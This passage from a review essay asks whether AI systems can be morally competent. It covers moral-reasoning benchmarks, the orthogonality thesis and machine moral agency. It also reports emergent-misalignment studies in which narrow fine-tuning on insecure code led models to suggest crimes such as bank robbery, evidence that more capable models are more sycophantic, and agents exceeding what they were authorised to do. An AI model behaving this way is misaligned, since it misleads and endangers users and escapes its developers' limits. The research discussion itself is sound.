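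Irrelevant text can change a weak model's moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before unrelated moral questions. Some questions were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. After unpleasant stories, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, became over 30 per cent less likely on average to choose the right action in easy cases. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions.

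Later work from Kilov's group is more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old ones. The lists often changed in length, but for every model their content stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

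This result is reassuring about distraction, but it covers only changes that shouldn't matter. A model that overlooked Martin's brakes in both versions would still count as stable. The researchers also chose the cases with the clearest moral vocabulary, whereas the earlier study had removed such words, so the two results don't really conflict. The paper dates from July 2026, and nobody seems to have published similar results for models released since.

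### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, is meant to test moral reasoning directly. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, which range from whether to finish a friend's unappetising meal to how an AI should allocate scarce medicine. They gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important, and negative weight to things a good answer should avoid. Chiu and colleagues applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote out before answering. As with WhatIfBench, another language model did the marking.

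On average, the models' reasoning met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, though a model can meet some of those just by not recommending anything illegal. It met 53 per cent of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations, and 48 per cent of those about explaining how competing considerations relate to one another. In a case about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini connected pupils' reliance on the tutor with the risk that they might think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

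But the written reasoning may not be what produces the answer, and some companies release only summaries of it. Across the 14 models, the quality of the reasoning did not reliably predict the quality of the final answer. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither figure was statistically significant.

There was also no full comparison between models and people. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) points out that we therefore can't tell whether a model that meets 60 per cent of the criteria is better or worse than a person. Experts did write sample answers to 30 cases, and those who argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria seem not to favour one side.

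Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 per cent of what the experts had listed, and GPT-5.4's covered 88 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. When they had those criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

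Giving models and people the same task is an improvement. Rewriting the criteria to be more general is less convincing, because a general criterion is easier for any answer to meet, good or bad, and because language models did the rewriting. Afterwards the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the best model 91.8, so the revised test barely separates them. The lists are also weaker evidence than they seem. Llama 3.2 3B captured 81 per cent of what the experts had listed, yet a story about a bad smell could put the same model off helping an injured stranger. Evidently a system can list what matters without being guided by it. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

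### Ratings of moral expertise

Some of the most favorable results come from asking people how good a model's moral answers seem. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) that people rated an AI's moral evaluations above those of other people, even though they could often tell which were the AI's. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

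The word "perceived" matters because an answer can seem good for its length, fluency, kind tone and confidence as well as for its reasons. If a model overlooks the brakes and sends Martin a warm, well-organised reply about used-car prices, a reader who also missed the brakes may think it excellent. Ratings can't reveal a failure that the raters share. They measure how persuasive an answer is, which depends only partly on competence.

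The experiments in *Discerning What Matters* have this weakness too. Professional philosophers scored no better than members of the public. Perhaps philosophers are no better at everyday problems, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise the better answers. On average, 73 per cent of raters agreed on the winner of each comparison, which shows that they were responding to something in common, but this could have been style. Kilov and colleagues suggest having models rephrase the human answers so that all the answers sound alike. Testers could also check the raters with two equally polished replies to Martin, only one of which mentions the brakes. If the raters don't prefer that one, there is little reason to trust their other ratings.

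### What standard should a machine meet?

People would fail some of these tests too. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings gave reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute some of this research, but nobody thinks people are perfectly consistent, so no human would be morally competent if competence required perfect consistency.

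This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single inconsistency as proof that a model understands nothing, but it does not excuse every failure. A man with a headache may be short with a stranger, but he will rarely conclude it is right to leave her bleeding in the road. A fair comparison requires giving people and machines the same test and measuring both how often and how badly they go wrong.

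Snoswell and colleagues propose that we expect machines to be reasonable, as we expect each other to be. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. A reasonable mistake is one that other people can understand and guard against, such as forgetting to mention the brakes in the rush of a sale. Delphi's approval of genocide, provided that it made everyone happy, was an unreasonable mistake.

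They also think an agent's verdict should depend on the reasons it gives, but none of the 69 papers they surveyed had tested this. Testers could start by changing a fact that a model gives as its reason. If it tells Martin to speak up because Colin doesn't know about the brakes, they can add that Colin does know and see whether the advice changes. Most people would pass this test about brakes, though plenty would fail a similar one about stockings.

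The human standard is the right one for deciding whether a machine could learn morality as people do, but it may not be enough for deciding whether to rely on the machine. In Haas and colleagues' example of allocating organs for transplant, we might reasonably demand more of a model than of a doctor, because every hospital that used the model would repeat its mistakes, while doctors make different mistakes and can catch each other's. We would also need to know how the model behaves when it isn't just giving advice. A model that always advised Martin to mention the brakes might still omit them if its job was to sell the car.

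## From knowing what is right to doing it

People often fail to do what they know is right, as the man who kept the wallet did. We assume he cares somewhat about doing right but cares more about the cash. We can't assume that a machine cares about doing right at all. It may have learned what people ought to do much as it learned the rules of chess, without caring whether they do it.

This leaves a gap in the hopeful argument. By definition, a human-level AI has every cognitive ability of a normal adult, but caring about other people doesn't seem to be a cognitive ability. Either caring comes with those abilities, or a machine would have to learn it as well.

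### What the orthogonality thesis denies

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it in 2012. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money usually isn't one, because people want it for what it buys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. His best-known example is a machine far cleverer than any human whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything into paperclips, including people, even though it bears them no ill will.

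Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks that, taken literally, it is false. An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could use a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to handle, and claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

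One of his arguments uses an imaginary oracle, an AI that accurately predicts what would follow from any action. Suppose engineers attached it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. The AI could use the oracle to predict the results of each possible action, then choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with a stupid goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence must have good goals has to say that nobody could ever build such an oracle, or that it would stop working when an AI with a bad goal used it.

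Armstrong's argument about human-level AI relies mostly on human examples. People of normal intelligence have included saints, serial killers and self-cannibals. He thinks that if engineers could build an AI with human abilities, they could probably build one with the goals of any person who ever lived. This seems right as a claim about what is possible, though nobody yet knows how to deliberately give a machine a saint's goals.

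If almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then so is the goal of treating people decently. Armstrong advises designers to work carefully at instilling the goals they value, which would be pointless if they couldn't succeed. So the thesis doesn't imply that clever machines will be wicked, as people often assume, and a sceptic can't use it to show that an AI could never learn to be moral. It counts only against the hope that a machine will become moral simply by becoming clever enough.

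The thesis also leaves open which combinations of ability and goals are likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack nearly always comes sorted by suit. Training might similarly produce some combinations far more often than others.

### Reasoning about what to want

Some philosophers think that this account of intelligence leaves out half of reason. An intelligent person works out how to get what she wants, but she can also ask whether it is worth wanting. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because we can't tell in advance how far it will take us. His argument runs roughly like this:

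1. People who live together have to justify their actions to one another.
2. "It's good for me" will not persuade anybody else, so a justification has to treat other people's interests as counting too.
3. Someone who accepts this within her own group has no good reason to stop there, since "they aren't us" is no better a reason than "they aren't me".

Reason therefore leads from self-interest towards equal concern for everyone, but someone can accept that conclusion without acting on it. Singer relies partly on the discomfort most people feel when their behaviour conflicts with principles they profess. A machine might notice the same conflict and hardly be troubled by it. A machine powerful enough to ignore us would also have little need to justify itself to us.

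Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon apply a similar thought to AI. They argue that because humans can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips should be able to as well, and it would then see that paperclips are not worth sacrificing everything else. The philosopher Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine able to reconsider its goal may still have no motive to change it. It could write the best ethics paper in history, conclude that it ought to stop making paperclips, and still carry on, because stopping would not serve its only goal.

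Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies, as before, that this would at most make the machine good at moral reasoning. He may be dismissing the suggestion too quickly, because Railton is talking about responding to moral considerations, and someone who sees that a child is drowning and walks on has not responded well. But Railton's suggestion is a hypothesis about how minds learn, and only evidence can settle it.

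In this reply, Dung also assumes that only an agent's existing goals can move it. Humans seem to be counterexamples, since people change what they live for. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as hunger, which reflection does not alter. But a hunger striker still wants food and refuses it for a cause, so her hunger does not explain what she does.

His other suggestion, that people and machines may simply differ, is more plausible. In reinforcement learning, developers train a machine by rewarding some results and not others, and they can choose the reward separately from the method. The same kind of training can produce a machine that wins a video game or one that goes round in circles for ever because circling earns points. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a machine could learn the full range of real-world tasks from just any reward. It is also unclear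 what final goals systems trained in other ways would have. Language models learn mostly by predicting text and receive rewards only later, so they may have no single final goal.

Another argument that a superintelligence must be moral comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Dung takes it from Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
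3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

These premises have support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the third premise, which philosophers call internalism. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it doesn't imply that learning ethics will improve anyone's behaviour. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everybody, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion that Dung says is not comforting.

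His reply creates a problem for testing machines. If internalism is true, good answers about Martin's brakes would not be enough to show that a machine judges anything to be wrong. We would also have to find out whether it is motivated to act accordingly.

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, describes what a machine would need to make moral judgements. He thinks a moral judgement is like a belief, because we try to get it right, and also like a desire, because it moves us. Moral judgement gives people some distance from their motives, because they can ask whether what they want to do would be good, and the answer can change what they do. A machine built to maximise a fixed reward lacks this distance because it cannot question the reward.

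Sparks doesn't think it would be enough for the machine to do what the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes, which is to learn people's preferences and try to satisfy them. Whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex. Even if the machine were certain that an act would satisfy everyone, it should be able to ask whether the act was right. Sparks concedes that nobody knows how to build such a machine, but he sees no reason to think it impossible.

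His account explains what reasoning about ends would involve, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine would do it. Sparks also asks what could end such reflection. Suppose a woman is offered a better job a long way from her sick father. She can step back from her wish for more money, but she relies on her love for her father to do so. If she stepped back from everything she cared about at once, she would have no basis for deciding. Reflection therefore seems most likely to improve an agent that already cares about several things, some of them worthwhile. The paperclip machine cares about only one thing, so it has little basis for questioning that goal.

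### Brain damage and psychopathy

A person may be able to lose moral conduct but keep moral knowledge, which would mean that the knowledge does not guarantee the conduct. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as EVR, to whom something like this seemed to have happened. He had been a successful accountant until the age of 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour and damaged the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost his jobs, went bankrupt after going into business with a disreputable partner, divorced twice, and could take hours to choose a restaurant.

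Saver and Damasio gave EVR five tests. He had to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, foresee the consequences of actions, work out how to reach social goals, predict what would happen next in cartoons, and discuss moral dilemmas. In a well-known dilemma of this type, a man must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that might save his wife. EVR did at least as well as normal adults on all five tests.

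One patient is enough to refute the claim that stated moral knowledge always produces good conduct, but not to show how often it fails to. EVR is also an imperfect example because he was more foolish than wicked, and much of the harm he did was to himself. The tests mostly measured explicit knowledge, since they covered only what he could say with nothing at stake. If the damage destroyed tacit knowledge, such as an ability to sense that a business partner is a crook, then he had lost some knowledge.

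In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle, and the other had a tumour removed. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. As adults they stole, lied, neglected their own children and showed little guilt. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on moral dilemmas, reasoning like young children who want to avoid punishment.

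This study is a greater threat to the hopeful argument, which depends on the claim that anyone who is creative and capable of counterfactual judgement can learn morality. Its two subjects had normal intelligence and good homes, but apparently couldn't learn it. However, they also failed to learn from their losses in a card game and ignored the future consequences of their choices, so their counterfactual judgement may have been poor. The researchers did not test how creative they were.

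Two cases are also very little evidence of how common this outcome is. Even if only 22 per cent of children with such injuries turned out this way, two children picked at random would both do so about one time in twenty. These two were probably not picked at random, since a child who recovered and grew up considerate would be less likely to come to a neurologist's attention.

It is not clear how well psychopaths understand right and wrong, although they are the usual example of people who know what is right and don't care. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared 10 psychopaths with 10 other inmates of secure hospitals. Most people think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because the teacher forbids it. The psychopaths instead treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the rules, perhaps because they wanted to seem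 reformed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) therefore gave 109 prisoners a version of the test in which they had to sort a fixed number of acts into each group, so calling everything immoral would not help. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, but his IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

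That conclusion is weaker than saying they can. With 109 people, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.19 in either direction. Someone could also sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people condemn. Still, if intelligence made people good, it would be surprising to find prisoners whose intelligence helped them identify moral wrongs but did not stop them from committing crimes.

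### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Researchers can deliberately change how a machine behaves and see what else changes, which would be unethical to do to a person. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. This didn't happen when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

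In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also caused it, in eight fields including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice had no such effect.

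Later studies have reported very different rates:

- In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of unrelated prompts.
- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial material raised the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7 per cent.
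- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that insecure code affected GPT-4o again, but that only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect in both of two training runs. Six never showed it.

Some of the variation in misalignment rates comes from how answers are marked. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-marked the same answers using different judges and thresholds, and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model on harmless but peculiar material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. So a rate of 5 per cent may reflect little more than the effect of unusual training, though rates of 30 or 40 per cent are much harder to dismiss.

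To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. Strengthening the most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They traced such features to web pages about villains and domination. A model that learns to give bad advice may therefore be learning to play a bad character, who also behaves badly on other subjects. However, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects,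 and insecure code and bad advice tend to produce different kinds of misconduct.

The experiments support the orthogonality thesis up to a point. Gupta and colleagues note that the models' scores on some standard tests of ability hardly fell in Betley's study, so their conduct had changed a great deal without any apparent change in intelligence. The models had probably kept their moral knowledge too. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples, which could hardly have taught a model ethics from scratch. Even examples unrelated to morality could help.

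But the effect also shows that changing one of a model's habits can change others. Training a model to deceive people about code also changed what it said about money and power. Good habits may spread in the same way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on examples that followed a written constitution. Its behaviour improved even in categories of danger that the examples left out. This is a little like what Railton expected, except that moral habits seem to depend more on one another than on general intelligence.

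All four models tested in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), including one that had learned from extra text about well-behaved AI, became misaligned after each of three narrow courses of training. If a model's good conduct is this easy to undo, it may not amount to much of a character. A decent programmer who spent a month writing careless code would not start recommending crimes. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because this training changes a model's weights directly and gives it no chance to object. Brain surgery similarly changed how EVR lived, even though his character was presumably more stable than any language model's.

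### Do more capable models behave better?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether scores on ethical tests rise with general ability. They combined the results of 12 tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on three ethical tests, marked so that a higher score always meant better behaviour or judgement.

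| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Models' scores on ETHICS correlated with their general capability about as strongly as SAT math scores correlate with ACT math scores, so ETHICS largely measured how capable a model was. On the two tests of conduct, more capable models did worse. The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same (−0.66) in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

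These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and many of the 26 were closely related. MACHIAVELLI scores also varied little between models, so the more capable ones scored only slightly worse. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that every test of conduct will show the same pattern as these two. But if good behaviour rose with moral knowledge, we would expect positive numbers in all three rows. In 2026, highly capable agents still sometimes went beyond what their developers had authorised.

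### Why clever machines seem kind

Many people expect intelligence to make a machine good. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies. They report 3,895 participants in total, though the sample sizes they list add up to 3,913. In one study, 695 people read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence or morality. People thought Tom was more moral when he was described as more intelligent, and they thought the same of OmegaAI.

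In another study, 739 people considered a scenario in which a pill raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. On a scale from 1 to 7, Tom's morality rating rose by only about 0.2 points, while OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

Participants might have meant only that a cleverer machine would know more about morality, which is reasonable. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told people that "intelligence" meant only skill at achieving one's goals. They asked separately about moral knowledge, such as understanding norms and justifying actions, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. In a study of 362 people, greater intelligence raised ratings of moral knowledge by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI, and ratings of moral motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.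 People trusted the improved OmegaAI about 2 points more, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

In the last study, 365 people said directly how they thought the increase in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. They expected it to make either one more motivated to act morally and also more dangerous, although the results on danger were inconsistent across the nine studies.

The design may exaggerate how strongly people associate intelligence with kindness. OmegaAI started with very low intelligence, and participants may have thought that such a simple machine could not be motivated to do anything, good or bad. The studies also relied on short descriptions of imaginary agents, and nearly all the participants were British. But the same pattern appeared when separate groups rated the clever and stupid versions, so it doesn't come only from watching one machine improve.

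Myers and Everett point out that the assumption may often be right at present. They cite recent research in which more capable models agreed better with people's moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. If people attribute it to intelligence instead, they may see less need for safety training, and the next capable model may not have received any.

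## When moral conduct amounts to moral agency

Suppose engineers build an AI carer that judges well and acts on its judgements. It works nights in a nursing home, where the rule is to give every resident all the tablets on her chart at nine o'clock. One evening it finds that a resident, Edith, has very low blood pressure, and she says she feels faint. One of her tablets would lower her blood pressure further and could easily make her fall. The carer rings the duty nurse, who doesn't answer. It leaves out that tablet, gives Edith the others, sits with her and keeps ringing. When the nurse arrives, the carer tells her that it broke the rule and explains why.

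Suppose also that the carer would pass the tests for moral competence. It would have given Edith the tablet if her blood pressure had been normal, and the colour of her dressing gown would have made no difference. We would praise a human carer for this. In a similar case from the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019), a nurse refuses an order to medicate an unwilling patient, and the reader has to decide whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot. Many philosophers think it would, but they disagree about what the robot lacks.

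### A standard that the heating can meet

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask for very little. On their account, an agent needs three properties:

- **Interactivity.** It changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy.** It can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and evil if any of them violates it. A moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can qualify.

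The carer easily meets this standard, but so does the nursing home's heating if it responds to the temperature, comes on by itself at six and learns when the residents get up. The heating may even count as evil if it leaves Edith's bedroom freezing.

Floridi and Sanders also think that whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it. To Edith, the heating seems to adapt. An engineer who reads the code sees one fixed rule for learning, so at her level of detail the heating doesn't adapt. This is harmless as a way of classifying software, but whether a nurse is to blame for an injury can't depend on whether a neighbour or a neurologist describes her.

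Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that tornadoes also need no human help, and nobody thinks this makes them agents. This is a good objection to relying on autonomy alone, but tornadoes don't learn, so the heating is a better counterexample to the whole account. Floridi and Sanders can reply that their definition lets people identify and stop a harmful program without first deciding whether it has a mind. That is useful, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could hold the program responsible. Their moral agents are closer to what Moor called ethical impact agents.

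### Consciousness

Himma sets a higher standard in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. An agent has to perform acts, as dogs and people do but a tree growing leaves doesn't. A moral agent must also be able to deliberate about reasons, which people can do but dogs can't, and must be accountable for what it does. Himma's difficulty with machines is that he thinks deliberation and understanding require consciousness. He doesn't exclude them just because somebody made them.

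Philosophers use "consciousness" in two senses. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with the pain of a burnt hand. It is access conscious if its content is available for uses such as reasoning and memory. The dispute about moral agency is about phenomenal consciousness, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on what Claude can put into words concern something like access consciousness.

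Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs to experience anything. She lists four capacities that moral agency requires:

- **Action.** It acts on beliefs, desires and intentions.
- **Moral concepts.** It can apply ideas such as pain and wrongness correctly, including in new cases.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** It notices what matters, treats it as counting for or against an act, and changes its conduct accordingly.
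- **Moral understanding.** It can follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and extend them to similar cases.

She argues that none of these capacities requires experience. For example, a woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich acts on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to hold that belief. The carer seems to have all four. It treated Edith's low blood pressure as a reason not to give her the tablet, and it could explain this to the nurse. It could also work out that it shouldn't give a sedative to a resident who is barely breathing.

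The argument's weakness is that the woman with the passport is conscious, even if she feels nothing when she believes things about Switzerland. Her unfelt beliefs might count as beliefs only because they belong to a mind that is otherwise conscious. Semler grants that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof to her opponents. They could reply that every undisputed moral agent so far has been conscious, but all of those agents have also been human, and nobody thinks this alone makes being human a requirement.

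### Feeling pain

Véliz's condition is more specific than Himma's. She thinks a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel at least pleasure and pain. She imagines moral zombies, creatures that act exactly as we do but feel nothing. They give to charity and betray their friends without joy or remorse. She argues that one has to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. She also argues that something that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. A robot that carries a woman's heavy shopping does so because it was instructed to, not because her arms ache. Véliz would likewise say that Edith's broken hip would not matter to the carer, even if preventing falls is high on its list of priorities.

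Véliz also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models have made this untrue, at least as a description of their behaviour. The nurse could tell the carer that the low reading came from a cuff that was too big for Edith's arm. The carer could then measure again with a smaller cuff and give her the tablet, without anyone changing its program.

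The claim about pain is harder to answer. Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz supervised, replies that people often understand what they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that someone else is, and we can understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without having any idea what its pain is like. But Véliz requires only some sense of what pain and pleasure are, which everyone in Semler's examples has. Even people born unable to feel physical pain can be frightened or lonely, so their cases, like Helen Keller's, leave the question open.

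Feeling might add to the carer's knowledge, but the carer seems able to know what it ought to do without it. Although it doesn't know what a broken hip feels like, it can learn how much Edith dreads one, how long it would take to heal and what she would have to give up.

The other possibility is caring, on which Semler and Véliz disagree more deeply. Semler thinks a machine without experience could still want other people to be well. She relies on the common view that a desire is whatever works with beliefs to produce action. On that view, the carer wants Edith to be safe if it looks for ways to protect her and keeps trying when the first one fails. Véliz thinks only something that can feel can really want anything. Both would expect the same conduct from the carer, so no test of its conduct could decide between them. Evidence about psychopaths doesn't settle the question either, since a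 person who feels little for others may be a bad moral agent rather than no agent at all.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first, which is much the same as the argument from practical wisdom, is that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules. The second is that a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. They compare such a machine to a racist soldier who obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy combatants, but enlisted because he wanted to kill people of the enemy's race. Most of us would rather not send him to war, although his conduct is faultless.

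The machine doesn't have the racist's bad reasons, and Purves and colleagues think it has no reasons at all, because having one requires beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of taking something to count in favour of an act. They accept that this objection to autonomous weapons could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Reasons matter in the nursing home too. One carer might withhold the tablet because Edith could be hurt, and another because its developers had rewarded it for keeping the number of recorded accidents low. Both would act the same way that night, but testers could try to tell them apart by setting up a case in which a resident might fall and nobody would record it. The second carer would probably not protect her, whereas the first would still have reason to.

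Purves and colleagues could accept this result and still deny that Edith's safety was the carer's reason. Whether they are right depends on what beliefs and desires are. As Semler points out, feelings play no part in the most popular theories of belief. These theories define a belief as an internal representation, by the pattern of behaviour it helps explain, or by its causes and effects. If any of them is right, a machine could come to have beliefs through training, and under the popular theories of desire, it could have desires too.

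Existing machines may still not be moral agents. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that current language models have no mental states and so don't really act. She submitted it in January 2025, before Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds two numbers. That kind of evidence is directly relevant to whether a model has internal representations, so her conclusion about language models may need to be reconsidered.

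The thesis also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do wrong, while a responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for it. If the carer had judged badly and Edith had suffered a stroke without her tablet, we might say that the carer acted wrongly but not blame it, as we say that a small boy was wrong to hit his sister when he is too young to deserve much blame.

### Whether sampling is choosing

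A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then usually picks one at random, with likelier words picked more often. A carer that uses such a model might give Edith the tablet if the same evening happened again. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this is not a choice. In his view, we are responsible only for acts that we can treat as our own commitments, to stand by or disown. This requires thoughts that mean something to the one who has them. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks that the outputs of language models, too, have meaning only because people interpret them.

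He is right about randomness. If the carer had protected Edith because a coin came up heads, it would deserve no credit. But developers can switch the randomness off, so that the model always uses the most likely word, and nobody on either side would think that doing so made the model a moral agent. Even with the randomness on, the draw hardly matters if the model makes "leave out the tablet" almost certain. Anything that deserves to be called a decision would have to be in the process that made those words so likely, and that process uses Edith's blood pressure.

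Functionalists, who think mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause, would say such a process could include real beliefs. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a machine's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists can agree, because their theory also concerns how a machine's internal states are organised. A thermometer can do nothing with its reading, but the carer can compare Edith's reading with yesterday's, suspect an error and measure again. If it finds an error, it seems natural to say it had been mistaken.

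Compatibilists think a caused action can be free if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. This looks like the redescription fallacy again. Electrical signals govern what happens in a nurse's brain, and she responds to reasons through them. The carer might likewise respond to Edith's condition through statistical correlations.

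Keshet's point about commitment is better. He says a model may insist in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. If the carer protected Edith on Monday, gave the tablet to a woman in the same state on Tuesday, and saw no need to explain the difference, it would be hard to say it was committed to anything. But the carer could be given a lasting memory and trained to notice when its conduct conflicts with its past decisions, and to defend or correct that conduct, which many people do badly.

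### Standing behind one's words

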